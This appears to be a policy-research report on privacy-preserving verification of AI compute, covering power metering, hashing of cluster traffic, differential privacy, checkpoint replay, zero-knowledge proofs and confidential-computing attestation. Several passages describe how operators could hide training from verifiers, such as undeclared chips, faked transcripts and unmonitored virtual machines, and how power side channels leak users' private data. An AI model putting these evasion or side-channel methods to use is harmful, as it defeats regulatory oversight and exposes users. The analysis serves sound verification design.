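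The declarations a company makes to the verifier reveal a lot about its plans, even though the current trace contains no code. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all of it, so the verifier needs a recording of every kind of work. A company about to launch a new service might have to show it to the verifier before customers see it. The verifier also needs more than one recording session, because in a rough check, a monitor using references from a single day flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. It also has to supervise the recordings and test the finished monitor with work it knows to be training.

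Network traffic can provide a more exact record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a cluster. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the results agree.

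The number of checks does not depend on the amount of traffic. If a share q of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A site with ten times the traffic and the same share of false records would need the same number of checks.

The verifier worries that the device will skip some traffic, and the operator worries that it will send out more than hashes. Cankaya and colleagues address both worries with optical splitters, pieces of glass that send a copy of a fibre's light down a second fibre. The operator gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can confirm that it contains only the expected hashes. Each side relies on processors it trusts and watches the other side's through a splitter. This is a big advantage over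 a guarantee processor, which both sides have to trust.

The verifier could still use a hash to confirm a guess at a short, predictable message. Hashing many messages together would make guessing impractical. But if the verifier then asked about that hash, the operator would have to send the whole group to the secure facility.

The greater loss of privacy is to users, because the operator has to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. For a chatbot, that means every conversation. Keeping the data for only a few days, as Baker and colleagues suggest for stored inputs, would help here too.

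Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. It would cover only the traffic that crosses the cluster's boundary, so work whose results stay inside the cluster would need other checks.

### What else the readings give away

Rahman and Tajdari's monitor has no access to the model's weights or training data, which is why they describe its nine readings as "privacy-preserving". Other people can still draw further conclusions from those readings.

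*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used only power and temperature readings, which any user with an ordinary account could have collected. The readings were taken seven times a second for two minutes while known language and vision models ran on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre chip. From these, one classifier identified a model's family more than 89% of the time on average, and a second identified design details, such as the number of layers, without error.

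The researchers identified each model from a short list of public ones, so they have not shown that anyone could identify a secret model. The design details matter more to a developer with an unreleased model, because they could help a competitor even if the model is not on any list of candidates.

When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem, NVIDIA replied that customers should switch telemetry off for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and chips shared between several users. That advice is sensible, but it conflicts with using telemetry for governance. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software records power and temperature. How much these readings reveal depends on how often the software takes them and who can see them.

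Average power can also carry information about a model. In *WattGPU*, Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez (2026) predicted the average power draw of 42 open language models on eight types of chip, using only public descriptions of the models and chips. For batch work on a chip the method had not seen, the typical error was 3.4% or less. For live services it was up to 13.5%. The study did not try to identify models from their power draw, which would be harder because several models could draw the same power. At 400 watts, an error of 3.4% is about 14 watts, so an observer could probably rule out some models but not identify one with confidence.

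Other research recovers information about users. *PAGE404* (2026) estimates the length of a prompt and its answer from small delays on a shared chip, using a one-billion-weight model from Google. Length could help someone tell a quick question from a long document. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite research, some of it co-written by Kulp, that reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a model were active. This is possible because many large models choose a few of these parts, called experts, for each word, and the choice depends on the text.

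*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chip's power draw can reveal information about a user's private text. Some newer models compress the conversation so far into a running summary of fixed size, which affects how the model processes later requests and therefore how much power the chip draws. In the experiment, several users shared an A100, and an ordinary account could read the power draw of the whole chip but could not see the victim's text or answers. Fu and colleagues used the power drawn while the model processed later public requests to infer the age of the person who had written the private text.

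The researchers worked under favourable conditions, since they knew the model, could repeat the same requests many times and used authors from a synthetic collection. A log with one reading a second might be too coarse for this attack. Still, the power readings carried information about the private text's author even though the text never left the model.

The attackers in these experiments shared the machine or had an account on it. If a regulator logged every chip's power use, its logs would be another target, and an intruder could copy the readings for thousands of chips at once.

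### Choosing the sampling rate and deleting the traces

The verifier can reduce these risks by taking fewer readings, but the number of readings is a poor guide to what they reveal.

| Measurement | Readings in a day | What researchers used it to find |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the whole site, twice a second | 172,800 per site | Whether a large job has the rhythm of training (simulated) |
| Nine telemetry readings, once a second | 777,600 per chip | Whether the chip is training a model |
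| Power and temperature, seven times a second | 1.2 million per chip | The model's family and some design details |
| Supply current, 200,000 times a second | 17 billion per chip | Whether the chip is doing its declared work |
| Supply current, ten million times a second | 864 billion per chip | Whether the work is training, inference or neither |

The last row has about 700,000 times as many readings as the power and temperature row, but the researchers used them for a less intrusive purpose. Someone else with the same trace could try to identify the model. Most of the extra detail isn't needed. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate from ten million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

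Kimpson and colleagues found a fairly sharp lower limit for a site-wide meter, which needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with fast readings that each averaged a full second. A one-second average covers a whole cycle of a once-a-second pulse, so the high and low parts cancel out.

Averaging does much less to hide a model's usual power level. If a large model draws 50 watts more than a small one, their hourly averages still differ by 50 watts. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies partly on these levels, which is one reason it can work with a single reading a second. Taking less frequent readings from each chip could therefore remove the pulse that the verifier needs while still revealing the power level, which a competitor could use to learn about the model.

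Measuring the combined power of many chips is a better way to detect joint training while obscuring individual users' activity. Suppose the power of each of 10,000 chips varies by 100 watts. If the chips are training together, the variations add up to a million watts. If they are doing unrelated work, the variations partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 10,000 watts. One user's effect on one chip, at most 100 watts, would be 1% of that. Someone could still recover it by averaging repeated measurements, but would need about 10,000 repetitions just to make it as large as the remaining background variation.

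A verifier who only wants to know whether a site hosts a large training run should therefore meter the whole site. If the readings suggest a large run, the verifier won't know which tenant is responsible but can ask the operator. Meters on individual chips make more sense when the agreement covers what each chip does.

The operator also needs assurance that nobody will speed up the meter later. A software setting is weak protection because whoever controls the software can change it. An electrical filter can remove faster signals before they reach the meter. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter behind a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover every training rhythm they searched for. Four readings a second would be enough, with a filter that blocks signals faster than about 1.7 cycles a second.

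The raw trace doesn't have to leave the building. The meter could analyse each five-minute window itself, update the running score and delete the readings, so at four readings a second it would hold only 1,200 at a time. To set its threshold, it would need recordings made at the site while no large training run was under way, but it could then delete those too and keep only their suspicion scores. Deletion matters because noise in the final report would not protect a raw trace that somebody had kept.

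Immediate deletion disadvantages an innocent operator, who may want to use the trace to show that a batch of inference set off an alarm. The meter could keep the last day's readings encrypted and require a key from each side to open them. A day is long enough to dispute an alarm. A permanent archive would be much riskier, because someone could analyse it years later with methods that did not exist when the operator agreed to the meter.

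## Reducing measurements to a short answer

A meter that deletes its readings every five minutes still has to send out some answer. A single number or a "yes" is usually harmless on its own, but most of the privacy risk comes from combining several short answers.

### How short answers add up

Suppose a data centre reports only how many of its chips are in use. It reports 40,000 on Monday and 31,000 on Tuesday, the day a well-known customer moves to another provider. Anyone who has both reports can work out that the customer rented 9,000 chips, even though neither report names a customer. Statisticians call this differencing. It also works with two totals from the same day, if one covers all customers and the other covers all but one.

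Rounding protects the customer's privacy only if it is coarse. Rounded to the nearest 5,000, the totals before and after the customer left are 40,000 and 30,000, so the customer had between 5,000 and 15,000 chips. Rounded to the nearest 50,000, both totals are 50,000, which hides the customer's departure but would also hide the smuggling of 9,000 chips.

Yes-or-no answers have a similar weakness. The developer of the 90-day training run on 16,384 chips wanted to keep its utilisation private, but the verifier knows from the invoice that the run used at most 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The verifier can ask whether the total is above half of that, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Ten answers narrow the range by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives the utilisation to within 0.1 percentage points.

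Even asking the same question repeatedly can leak information. If the verifier asks every evening whether the run has passed 10²⁵ operations, the answer changes from no to yes on day 18. From that date and the invoice, the verifier can calculate that utilisation was between about 40% and 42%.

The parties should fix the questions, thresholds and dates in advance, and the device should sign no other answers. They should also limit the number of answers, which is called a query budget. Four yes-or-no answers a year can distinguish at most 16 cases. The budget has to cover everyone who can ask, because two agencies with ten yes-or-no questions each could pool their answers and narrow a value to one part in a million. For totals, a quarterly report is safer than a daily one, since arrivals and departures within the quarter partly cancel out. These restrictions slow detection and give the verifier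 less freedom to follow up a suspicion.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy protects a participant by adding random noise to the answer. Any report must be at most e^ε times as likely with the participant's data as without it, and vice versa. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7, so no single report is strong evidence that the participant's data was included.

For a count, the usual noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with scale

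b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one participant can change the count. The noise stays within 3b of zero 95% of the time.

Hiding one chip adds little error. With Δ = 1 and ε = 1, the reported total for a 40,000-chip site is usually within 3 of the truth. Hiding a small laboratory with eight chips raises the error to 24, which is still negligible for a site of this size. But hiding a tenant with 2,000 chips raises it to 6,000, so the site might report 34,000 or 46,000. The order of 2,400 chips in Malaysia could disappear without noticeably changing the total. Better mathematics can't fix this, because any method that hides a tenant's 2,000 chips from the verifier also hides the loss of 2,000 chips. Differential privacy therefore suits rules that are about large users but would otherwise expose small ones.

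Repeated reports weaken the protection because a verifier can average out fresh noise. The ε values of successive reports add up, so keeping the year's total at 1 would limit each of 365 daily reports to an ε of 1/365. Hiding even one chip would then require an error of up to about 1,100.

The operator must not choose the noise, because it could pick a number that hides a violation. A trusted meter could draw the noise instead, provided the verifier can't learn the number and subtract it.

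### Adding up sites without seeing them

Secure aggregation reveals a total while hiding the individual figures. Suppose three rival companies have 12,000, 15,000 and 13,000 chips, and a treaty limits their country's total. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its figure and the other subtracts.

| Company | True figure | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Figure sent |
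|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | – | +7,310 | +2,204 | 21,514 |
| B | 15,000 | −7,310 | – | +5,951 | 13,641 |
| C | 13,000 | −2,204 | −5,951 | – | 4,845 |

The masked figures add up to 40,000 because the secret numbers cancel out. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so each masked figure looks completely random.

The method requires negligible computation, even with 100 sites and 4,950 shared numbers. But if B and C share what they know, they can work out A's figure from the total. If one company fails to report, the numbers no longer cancel, so a practical system needs a recovery procedure. The total is still open to differencing. The method also doesn't prove that the companies reported truthfully, which would require each figure to come from a signed meter or an inspection.

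Secure aggregation can't enforce a limit on each site, because the verifier never learns the individual figures. It also offers little to a country where one company owns nearly all the chips.

### Committing to a training run

Counts are enough for a rule about how many chips someone has. If the rule concerns how a developer trained a model, the verifier needs evidence about the computation itself.

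Repeating the training and comparing hashes of the weights is not a reliable check, because a mismatch doesn't prove that the procedure was different. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that small differences in scheduling and rounding build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. Short stretches of training are easier to check because, as *SciCheck* (2026) notes, a few steps from a known starting point, with known data, are reproducible apart from tiny numerical differences.

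Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a verification scheme around such stretches:

1. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip, hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory and stores the hash. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in other weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, its training data in order and periodic copies of all the weights, called checkpoints. It gives the verifier only hashes of these.
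3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer brings the matching transcript to a computing cluster that both sides trust. The verifier repeats a few randomly chosen stretches there and checks that each one leads approximately to the next checkpoint.

The number of inspections depends mainly on the size of run the verifier wants to catch. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and uses twice the permitted number of operations, with the second half spread over a year. At a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, that second half would occupy about 4,000 chips. With one snapshot every ten days on average, an inspected chip has about a 3.8% chance of holding incriminating evidence from the past month. Sixty inspections a year would then catch the run with 90% probability. At a limit close to the EU's 10²⁵, the verifier would need about 770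 inspections a year for the same probability.

The inspectors see no weights or data, but the scheme still reveals a lot. The verifier needs a directory of who owns each chip and a hashed transcript of every run it samples. This includes small runs, because part of a small model's weights looks just like part of a large one's. A regulator interested only in very large models would therefore also collect a partial record of smaller projects.

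Shavit did not build or test the system, and left open how to detect a fake transcript. Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could fake one by joining stretches from different runs. If a transcript has 10,000 stretches and one false join, repeating 60 of them has a 0.6% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest also running tests that need little compute on every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A developer could also submit "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden among the data.

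Requiring the developer to commit to the data and settings before training begins would make faking harder, because the developer could not yet know which weights the chips would record. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist at that point.

### Testing checkpoints and replays

Liu and Sharma (2026) have since tested parts of this approach in *Training Witnesses*. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, along with hashes of the data, and repeats a random selection of updates. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

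The training method stays private, but the verifier needs the starting weights. These are random numbers for a new model, whereas they are a valuable secret for a company adapting its own unreleased model. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs beside the training code, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption seems reasonable for a research leaderboard, which is their intended use, but poor for a government that controls the machines.

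*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the numerical results of honest replays differ across hardware and rejects anything outside that range. Across ten GPUs, the highest rate of false rejections was below 0.5% when the training settings stayed fixed. The method caught every attack they tried and added 14.3% to the computation. It offers no privacy during a dispute, because the reviewers need the data to repeat the work.

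A trusted cluster, similar to the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, could provide that privacy. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers while the developer guards the room around them. The developer can block radio signals, supervise the operators and stop anyone leaving with a storage device. Arms-control inspectors use information barriers for much the same purpose.

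If the cluster repeated 60 of the 10,000 stretches in the 5 × 10²⁵-operation run, and 5% of all the stretches were false, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the work would take about nine days. Building the cluster is the harder part. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list even a small cluster among the things engineers have yet to build.

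### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could make the shared building unnecessary. The developer writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, commits to every intermediate value and answers random challenges from the verifier. If any step is false, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. A sum with 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, takes 30 rounds to check, because each round halves the number of terms left to check. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

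Proofs take little computation to check but a lot to make. The most recent survey of the time and memory required is *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). It reports proving times for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Proving one step takes about two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a 7-billion-weight model, a single step requires about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software has to work through the model one layer at a time.

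At the same ratio, proving the 90-day run on the same 16,384 chips would take about 246 years. It would probably take longer, since full training changes every weight. The tests of full training are much smaller. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes almost a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a 2025 paper, shows that a proof can take much longer to produce than to check. It reports 17 to 31 seconds to prove a step, but a laptop can check the final proof, which is only 4.1 megabytes, in 0.18 seconds. Xia and colleagues list the paper's model size as not reported, so its faster proving times are hard to compare with theirs. They also list a company's claim to have proved the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. That claim comes from a blog post without peer review, and it concerns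 inference, which is much easier to prove than training.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training steps out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. Proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. The proof could support a rule about safety tests, but not a compute threshold, because it gives no evidence of how much computing the training used.

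Zero-knowledge proofs hide how an answer was computed but still reveal the answer, so they don't make an intrusive question safe. Liang and colleagues mention that an auditor could test a model on a single text, because an unusually good score suggests that the model memorised it. If the text came from a patient's file, the score could show that the hospital's records were in the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more general system, ZkAudit, in which auditors can request any function of the committed data and weights. That flexibility makes a query budget even more important.

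The same mathematics can also show that a developer stayed under a compute threshold. If each chip has a trusted meter that commits to its count, the developer only has to prove that the 16,384 committed numbers add up to less than the limit. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to prove the training itself, but the answer is reliable only if the meters are accurate.

| Tool | What it can prove | What still leaks | Main cost | Largest model tested |
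|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Nothing by itself; it blurs a count | An approximate count | Error, which grows with the size of the tenant | None needed |
| Secure aggregation | The sum of the reported figures | The total and its changes | Very little computing | None needed |
| Shavit's checkpoint scheme | Sampled chips did the work in the transcripts | Who owns the chips, and when sampled runs took place | Inspections and storage | None; design only |
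| Liu and Sharma's witnesses | Recorded updates probably followed the declared procedure | Starting weights, and whether a given text was in the data | Up to 19% more time | 2.02 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Each proved step was correct | The statement proved, such as the number of steps | About 1,000 times the original step | 13 billion weights, with only an add-on trained |
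| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The committed model achieved the score | The score | 131 seconds for the main operations | 13 billion weights |
| Re-running samples in a trusted cluster | Sampled stretches are reproducible | A pass or fail, if the room is secure | The repeated work and a guarded site | None in a jointly secured cluster |

### Chips outside the declaration

A proof covers only the work that the operator includes in it. Suppose the operator of a site with 40,000 H100s declares 31,000 of them and proves everything those chips did. Every proof would be valid, but the other 9,000 chips, at 40% utilisation, could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly three times the EU's threshold.

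The verifier therefore needs an independent figure for the chips' total working time, perhaps from inspections and power meters. It can then check whether the declared work fills that time. In the simplest version from Baker and colleagues,

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × U)

where U is the highest utilisation the verifier considers possible. A lower value would credit the developer with more hours than the work may have needed, and a hidden job could fit into the difference.

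This caution is hard on honest developers. If the verifier thinks the 90-day run could have reached 50% utilisation instead of 40%, the declared work accounts for only 80% of the chip-hours. The remaining 20% could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a secret run above the EU's threshold. To clear itself, the developer might have to reveal its utilisation after all and explain why it was low.

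A dishonest developer can exploit the same calculation by overstating its declared work. It might report one job twice or submit code full of calculations that it never ran. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates and using software to detect pointless code. Those checks require access to more of the developer's material, so they should run inside the trusted cluster.

Even perfect accounts leave out data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit proposes counting chips at the factory and tracking them from there, since fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make such advanced chips in 2023. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips had left the factories by then, many without the security features his scheme needs.

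## Combining tenants' confidential computing with governance attestation

A verifier that knows about every chip in a data centre may still be unable to see what the chips are doing, because tenants can rent them in a confidential mode meant to stop anyone outside from reading the tenant's code or data. A governance mechanism would also give the verifier assurance that certain claims about the same work are true. NVIDIA designed the mode for tenants, and it switches off some of the measurements a verifier would most want.

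### How confidential mode works

A GPU can't provide the protection alone. It needs a recent Intel or AMD server processor (the CPU), which runs the tenant's software in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and operators often run several on one server. The CPU encrypts the memory of a confidential one with a key that the operator's software can't obtain. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the GPU joins in:

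1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and closes its memory and most of its control settings to the rest of the server.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret key.
3. The tenant checks the signed attestation before running any work.
4. The CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data through a staging area in ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer. The encryption changes with every message, so the operator can't replay an old one.
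5. When the job ends, the GPU clears its memory and destroys the keys.

The check in step 3 covers both the CPU and the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service examines the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, and the tenant then sends in secrets such as the key that decrypts its model.

The operator can still see some information in confidential mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a test that read all 4.2 million positions in an H100's control registers. In confidential mode, 1,042 of them still returned values, not all of which NVIDIA documents. The contents of commands from the driver to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but most of the information about those commands was not, so the operator could see when they ran. The time a large memory transfer took also hinted at its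 size.

NVIDIA's confidential computing first covered one GPU per virtual machine. On Hopper servers, a tenant can now protect all eight GPUs together, although data on the NVLink connections between them are unencrypted. NVIDIA therefore includes the four switches between the GPUs in the attestation. Blackwell servers encrypt these connections, so the older objection that confidential computing is limited to a single chip no longer holds.

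The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection in the rack, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers as adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

Large systems are harder to check than single servers. In the abstract of a June talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention a solution for several machines. They also list as an open problem how to tie separate components together so that nobody can relay or substitute an answer. Otherwise, a genuine GPU in another room could answer a check meant for the one doing the work.

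### What the protection costs

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that confidential computing adds no overhead to calculations inside the GPU but does add overhead to any data crossing an encrypted link. They work for Tinfoil, which serves AI models from protected hardware.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) traces much of the slowdown in confidential mode to the commands that start each piece of work on the GPU. A command took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In one test, generating each round of tokens took about 185 commands, which added over two milliseconds per round. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of commands once and starting it with a single command. In a synthetic test, doing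 so cut the extra time from 141% to 4%.

| Work | Tested by | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, well-tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% |
| Inference, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 30–40% |
| Inference, software adapted by NVIDIA | NVIDIA | B300 | 1–7.5% |
| Training | Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Training all of a model's weights | Verma and Drean | Eight H200s or B300s | 18–21% |
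| Training a small add-on | Verma and Drean | Eight H200s or B300s | 30–32% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which is near the top of the range in its own results. The two training studies used different software and models, and Verma and Drean ran each training test only once per mode, so the gap between the studies' results may not mean much. Neither study measured training across several servers, where the slowdown could be greater.

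This uncertainty makes it harder for a verifier to account for a site's chip-hours. A developer whose well-tuned software loses only 10% to confidential mode could claim a 21% loss and use the difference for hidden work.

### Where the two promises collide

Confidential mode disables the performance counters because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. It also limits remote management to anonymous information about the card's health. Asad and Grunseid found that the mode restricts precise timers and that NVIDIA's profiling software stops tracing the GPU's work. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attack, in which performance counters revealed secrets because the operations a chip performed depended on the data.

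A verifier therefore can't simply ask for the counters to be turned back on. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that turns on the counters and keeps the encryption, but a tenant can see from the attestation report that this mode is active and would be unwise to load a secret model.

But governance metering doesn't require the detail that makes counters dangerous. An attacker wants many readings taken during a short calculation, whereas a regulator may need only one total for a 90-day run. NVIDIA could write firmware that reads the counters inside the chip and signs only the final total, or only whether that total was below a limit. The tenant would have to trust the firmware to keep the intermediate readings inside the chip.

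The next difficulty is that both the tenant and the verifier would have to trust the GPU's firmware. It already handles the keys that protect the tenant's data, and it would now also have to produce the verifier's figure. Most of the firmware is closed, so neither side can read its source code. An update that fixed a leak for tenants might also change what the verifier receives, and the tenant would have to accept both changes or neither. If the meter were a separate module with its own hash, the tenant would at least know when the governance part had changed, but would still need the source code to find out how.

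Attestation can also reveal information about the tenant. The CPU's signed report contains a hash of the software that the virtual machine loaded at startup. If the tenant uses a publicly available chatbot server, anyone with a list of common packages can identify it from the hash. A private package is harder to identify, but if its hash appears in Texas on Monday and in Norway on Thursday, a verifier can guess that both jobs belong to the same tenant.

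An unfamiliar hash is also of little use to the verifier, because it doesn't reveal what the program does. An intermediary that both sides accept could read the full report, check the hash against a list of approved programs and pass on only the result. The intermediary could itself run in a confidential virtual machine.

### Three possible arrangements

The least intrusive arrangement leaves attestation to the tenant. A program in the tenant's virtual machine produces a claim, such as "this run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations", and signs it with a key tied to the attestation. The regulator receives the claim and never contacts the chip. This needs no new hardware, but the tenant chooses the claim and the program. The signature only identifies the program that produced the claim, so the regulator still has to inspect that program or insist on an approved one.

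The claim also covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. The two are isolated, so the first cannot detect the second. NVIDIA has supported running several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU, since 2025.

Gloria Z shows that even a small amount of hidden work would matter. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of their capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations in about four months, which is the stricter threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

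A second arrangement puts a governance module outside the virtual machine, where it can read totals but not code or data. These totals could include each GPU's hours of use and power consumption, as well as the number of operations it performed if NVIDIA provided a safe counter. They cover all the work on a GPU, whichever virtual machine it came from.

The module could also detect a change of virtual machine. NVIDIA assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine at a time, and each new virtual machine has to agree on a new secret key with the GPU. The chip could count these sessions, along with any restart outside confidential mode, and sign the count together with the hours. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so an operator could pass the check, shut the virtual machine down and put the GPU to other use. Hiding 1% of a GPU's time would take only 14 minutes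 a day, which a daily check could easily miss but a session count would reveal.

A power meter on the cable still works in confidential mode, though the readings change. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, software that had not been adapted for confidential mode left the GPU waiting so often that its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. A monitor that compares power readings with recordings of declared work would therefore need separate recordings for confidential mode.

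A regulator can't use totals to learn about the content of the work, such as whether a developer trained on DNA sequences. To find out, the regulator and the tenant could agree on a monitor that runs inside the virtual machine. They would publish its source code so that anyone could build it and confirm that its hash matched the one in the attestation report. The monitor would have access to the unencrypted data but send out only the agreed answer.

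Confidential computing protects the virtual machine from the operator, but a tenant with administrator rights could still stop a monitor or feed it false data. To prevent this, the published package would have to include the whole operating system, and the tenant's code would have to run without those rights. Gloria Z adds that a secure system should leave out remote login and tools for installing software, since an attacker could use them to change the system after the check. This restriction suits a finished service but would be much more inconvenient during a training run, when engineers may need to log in to find out why the run has stopped.

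### A training run on 1,024 rented GPUs

Suppose a tenant rents 1,024 B200s for 90 days to train a model with 100 billion weights, and the regulator wants to know whether the run stayed below 10²⁵ operations. At a peak of about 2,000 trillion operations a second each, the GPUs could perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the regulator can't tell from the invoice alone. With confidential mode on, the tenant runs the GPUs at 35% utilisation and uses 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

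The GPUs sit in 128 servers with eight GPUs each. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* require every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses more than one GPU must use all eight. The tenant therefore has 128 virtual machines and checks 128 CPU reports and 1,024 GPU reports at start-up. Each server encrypts the connections between its own GPUs, but the tenant's software has to encrypt traffic between servers. On Vera Rubin hardware, the tenant would need 15 racks instead of 128 servers.

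| Party | Tenant attests alone | Module outside reads totals | Published monitor inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Its own job and the claim it passes on | Its own job and the signed total | Its own job, the monitor's source code and its answer |
| Operator | Hours, power, and the amount and timing of encrypted traffic | The same, plus the totals if they are sent unencrypted | Hours, power, and the amount and timing of encrypted traffic |
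| Vendor | Which chips the tenant checked and when, if it uses the vendor's online service | The same, plus any totals sent through the vendor | Which chips the tenant checked and when, if it uses the vendor's online service |
| Regulator | The claim, and evidence of which program made it | "Below 10²⁵", or the 1,024 totals if the rules allow | "Below 10²⁵", and evidence that the approved monitor ran |

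If the tenant attests alone, its program can calculate the total number of operations without a hardware counter. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight per token, so for a model with about 100 billion weights, 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations correspond to 9.3 trillion tokens. A dishonest tenant's program could leave out half of the tokens. A published monitor could calculate the total from the data it observes, without revealing the size of the model or the amount of training data to the regulator.

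The outside module would be best for this claim, because it needs no access to the tenant's software and the tenant can't tamper with it from inside the virtual machine. But it depends on a counter that NVIDIA disables. Until NVIDIA offers a safe counter, the module can confirm only the hours, which give the regulator the same upper limit as the invoice. For now, the regulator could combine those hours with a claim from an approved program in each virtual machine.

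In all three arrangements, the regulator should avoid collecting the raw attestation reports. The reports would reveal 1,024 permanent chip identifiers and the hash of the tenant's software, and the regulator would receive a new set of reports each time the run restarted. An intermediary could instead check all the reports and confirm that 1,024 different, genuine GPUs took part.

If confidential mode reduces output by 10% to 21%, the tenant loses the equivalent of 102 to 215 of its GPUs. The governance claim adds little to that loss if the tenant already wanted protection from the operator. A tenant that didn't want it would attribute the whole loss to regulation.

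### Evidence from private AI services

Apple, Google and WhatsApp run AI services designed so that the companies can't read users' requests. Gloria Z describes the common pattern in a June 2026 study written for a fellowship at MIRI. The user's app asks the server for a signed attestation report, checks it, and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the server's protected area. The companies also publish records of their software releases or ways to inspect the code.

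These services are the closest thing in production to a published monitor. An auditor could request the same report that the app requests and learn which software is running without seeing anyone's messages. The software could then enforce rules as it runs. Gloria Z suggests that it could send every request through a safety filter and pass anything suspicious to a second private system, which would decide what to do. It could also record how much computing power is used.

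The services have to prevent a company from sending one person's requests to a specially modified server. Relays can hide who sent a request, and a public list of all software releases makes a secret version easier to detect. A governance scheme would also have the opposite problem, because an operator might send all the auditor's requests to a few compliant servers. The auditor would itself need to choose which chips to check, and to account for the others.

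None of this shows that the approach works for training. An AI service runs the same approved software on many servers, and its users don't need to change that software. Each user cares only about the server handling their request, whereas a regulator has to know about every server.

Gloria Z's best argument for combining confidential computing with governance attestation is that customers want private AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to make attestation reliable and their software easier to inspect. Regulators could then add their requirements to equipment that companies had bought for other purposes, instead of persuading them to install something new. A private service might be easier to audit than an ordinary one, because outsiders could check how it handles data.

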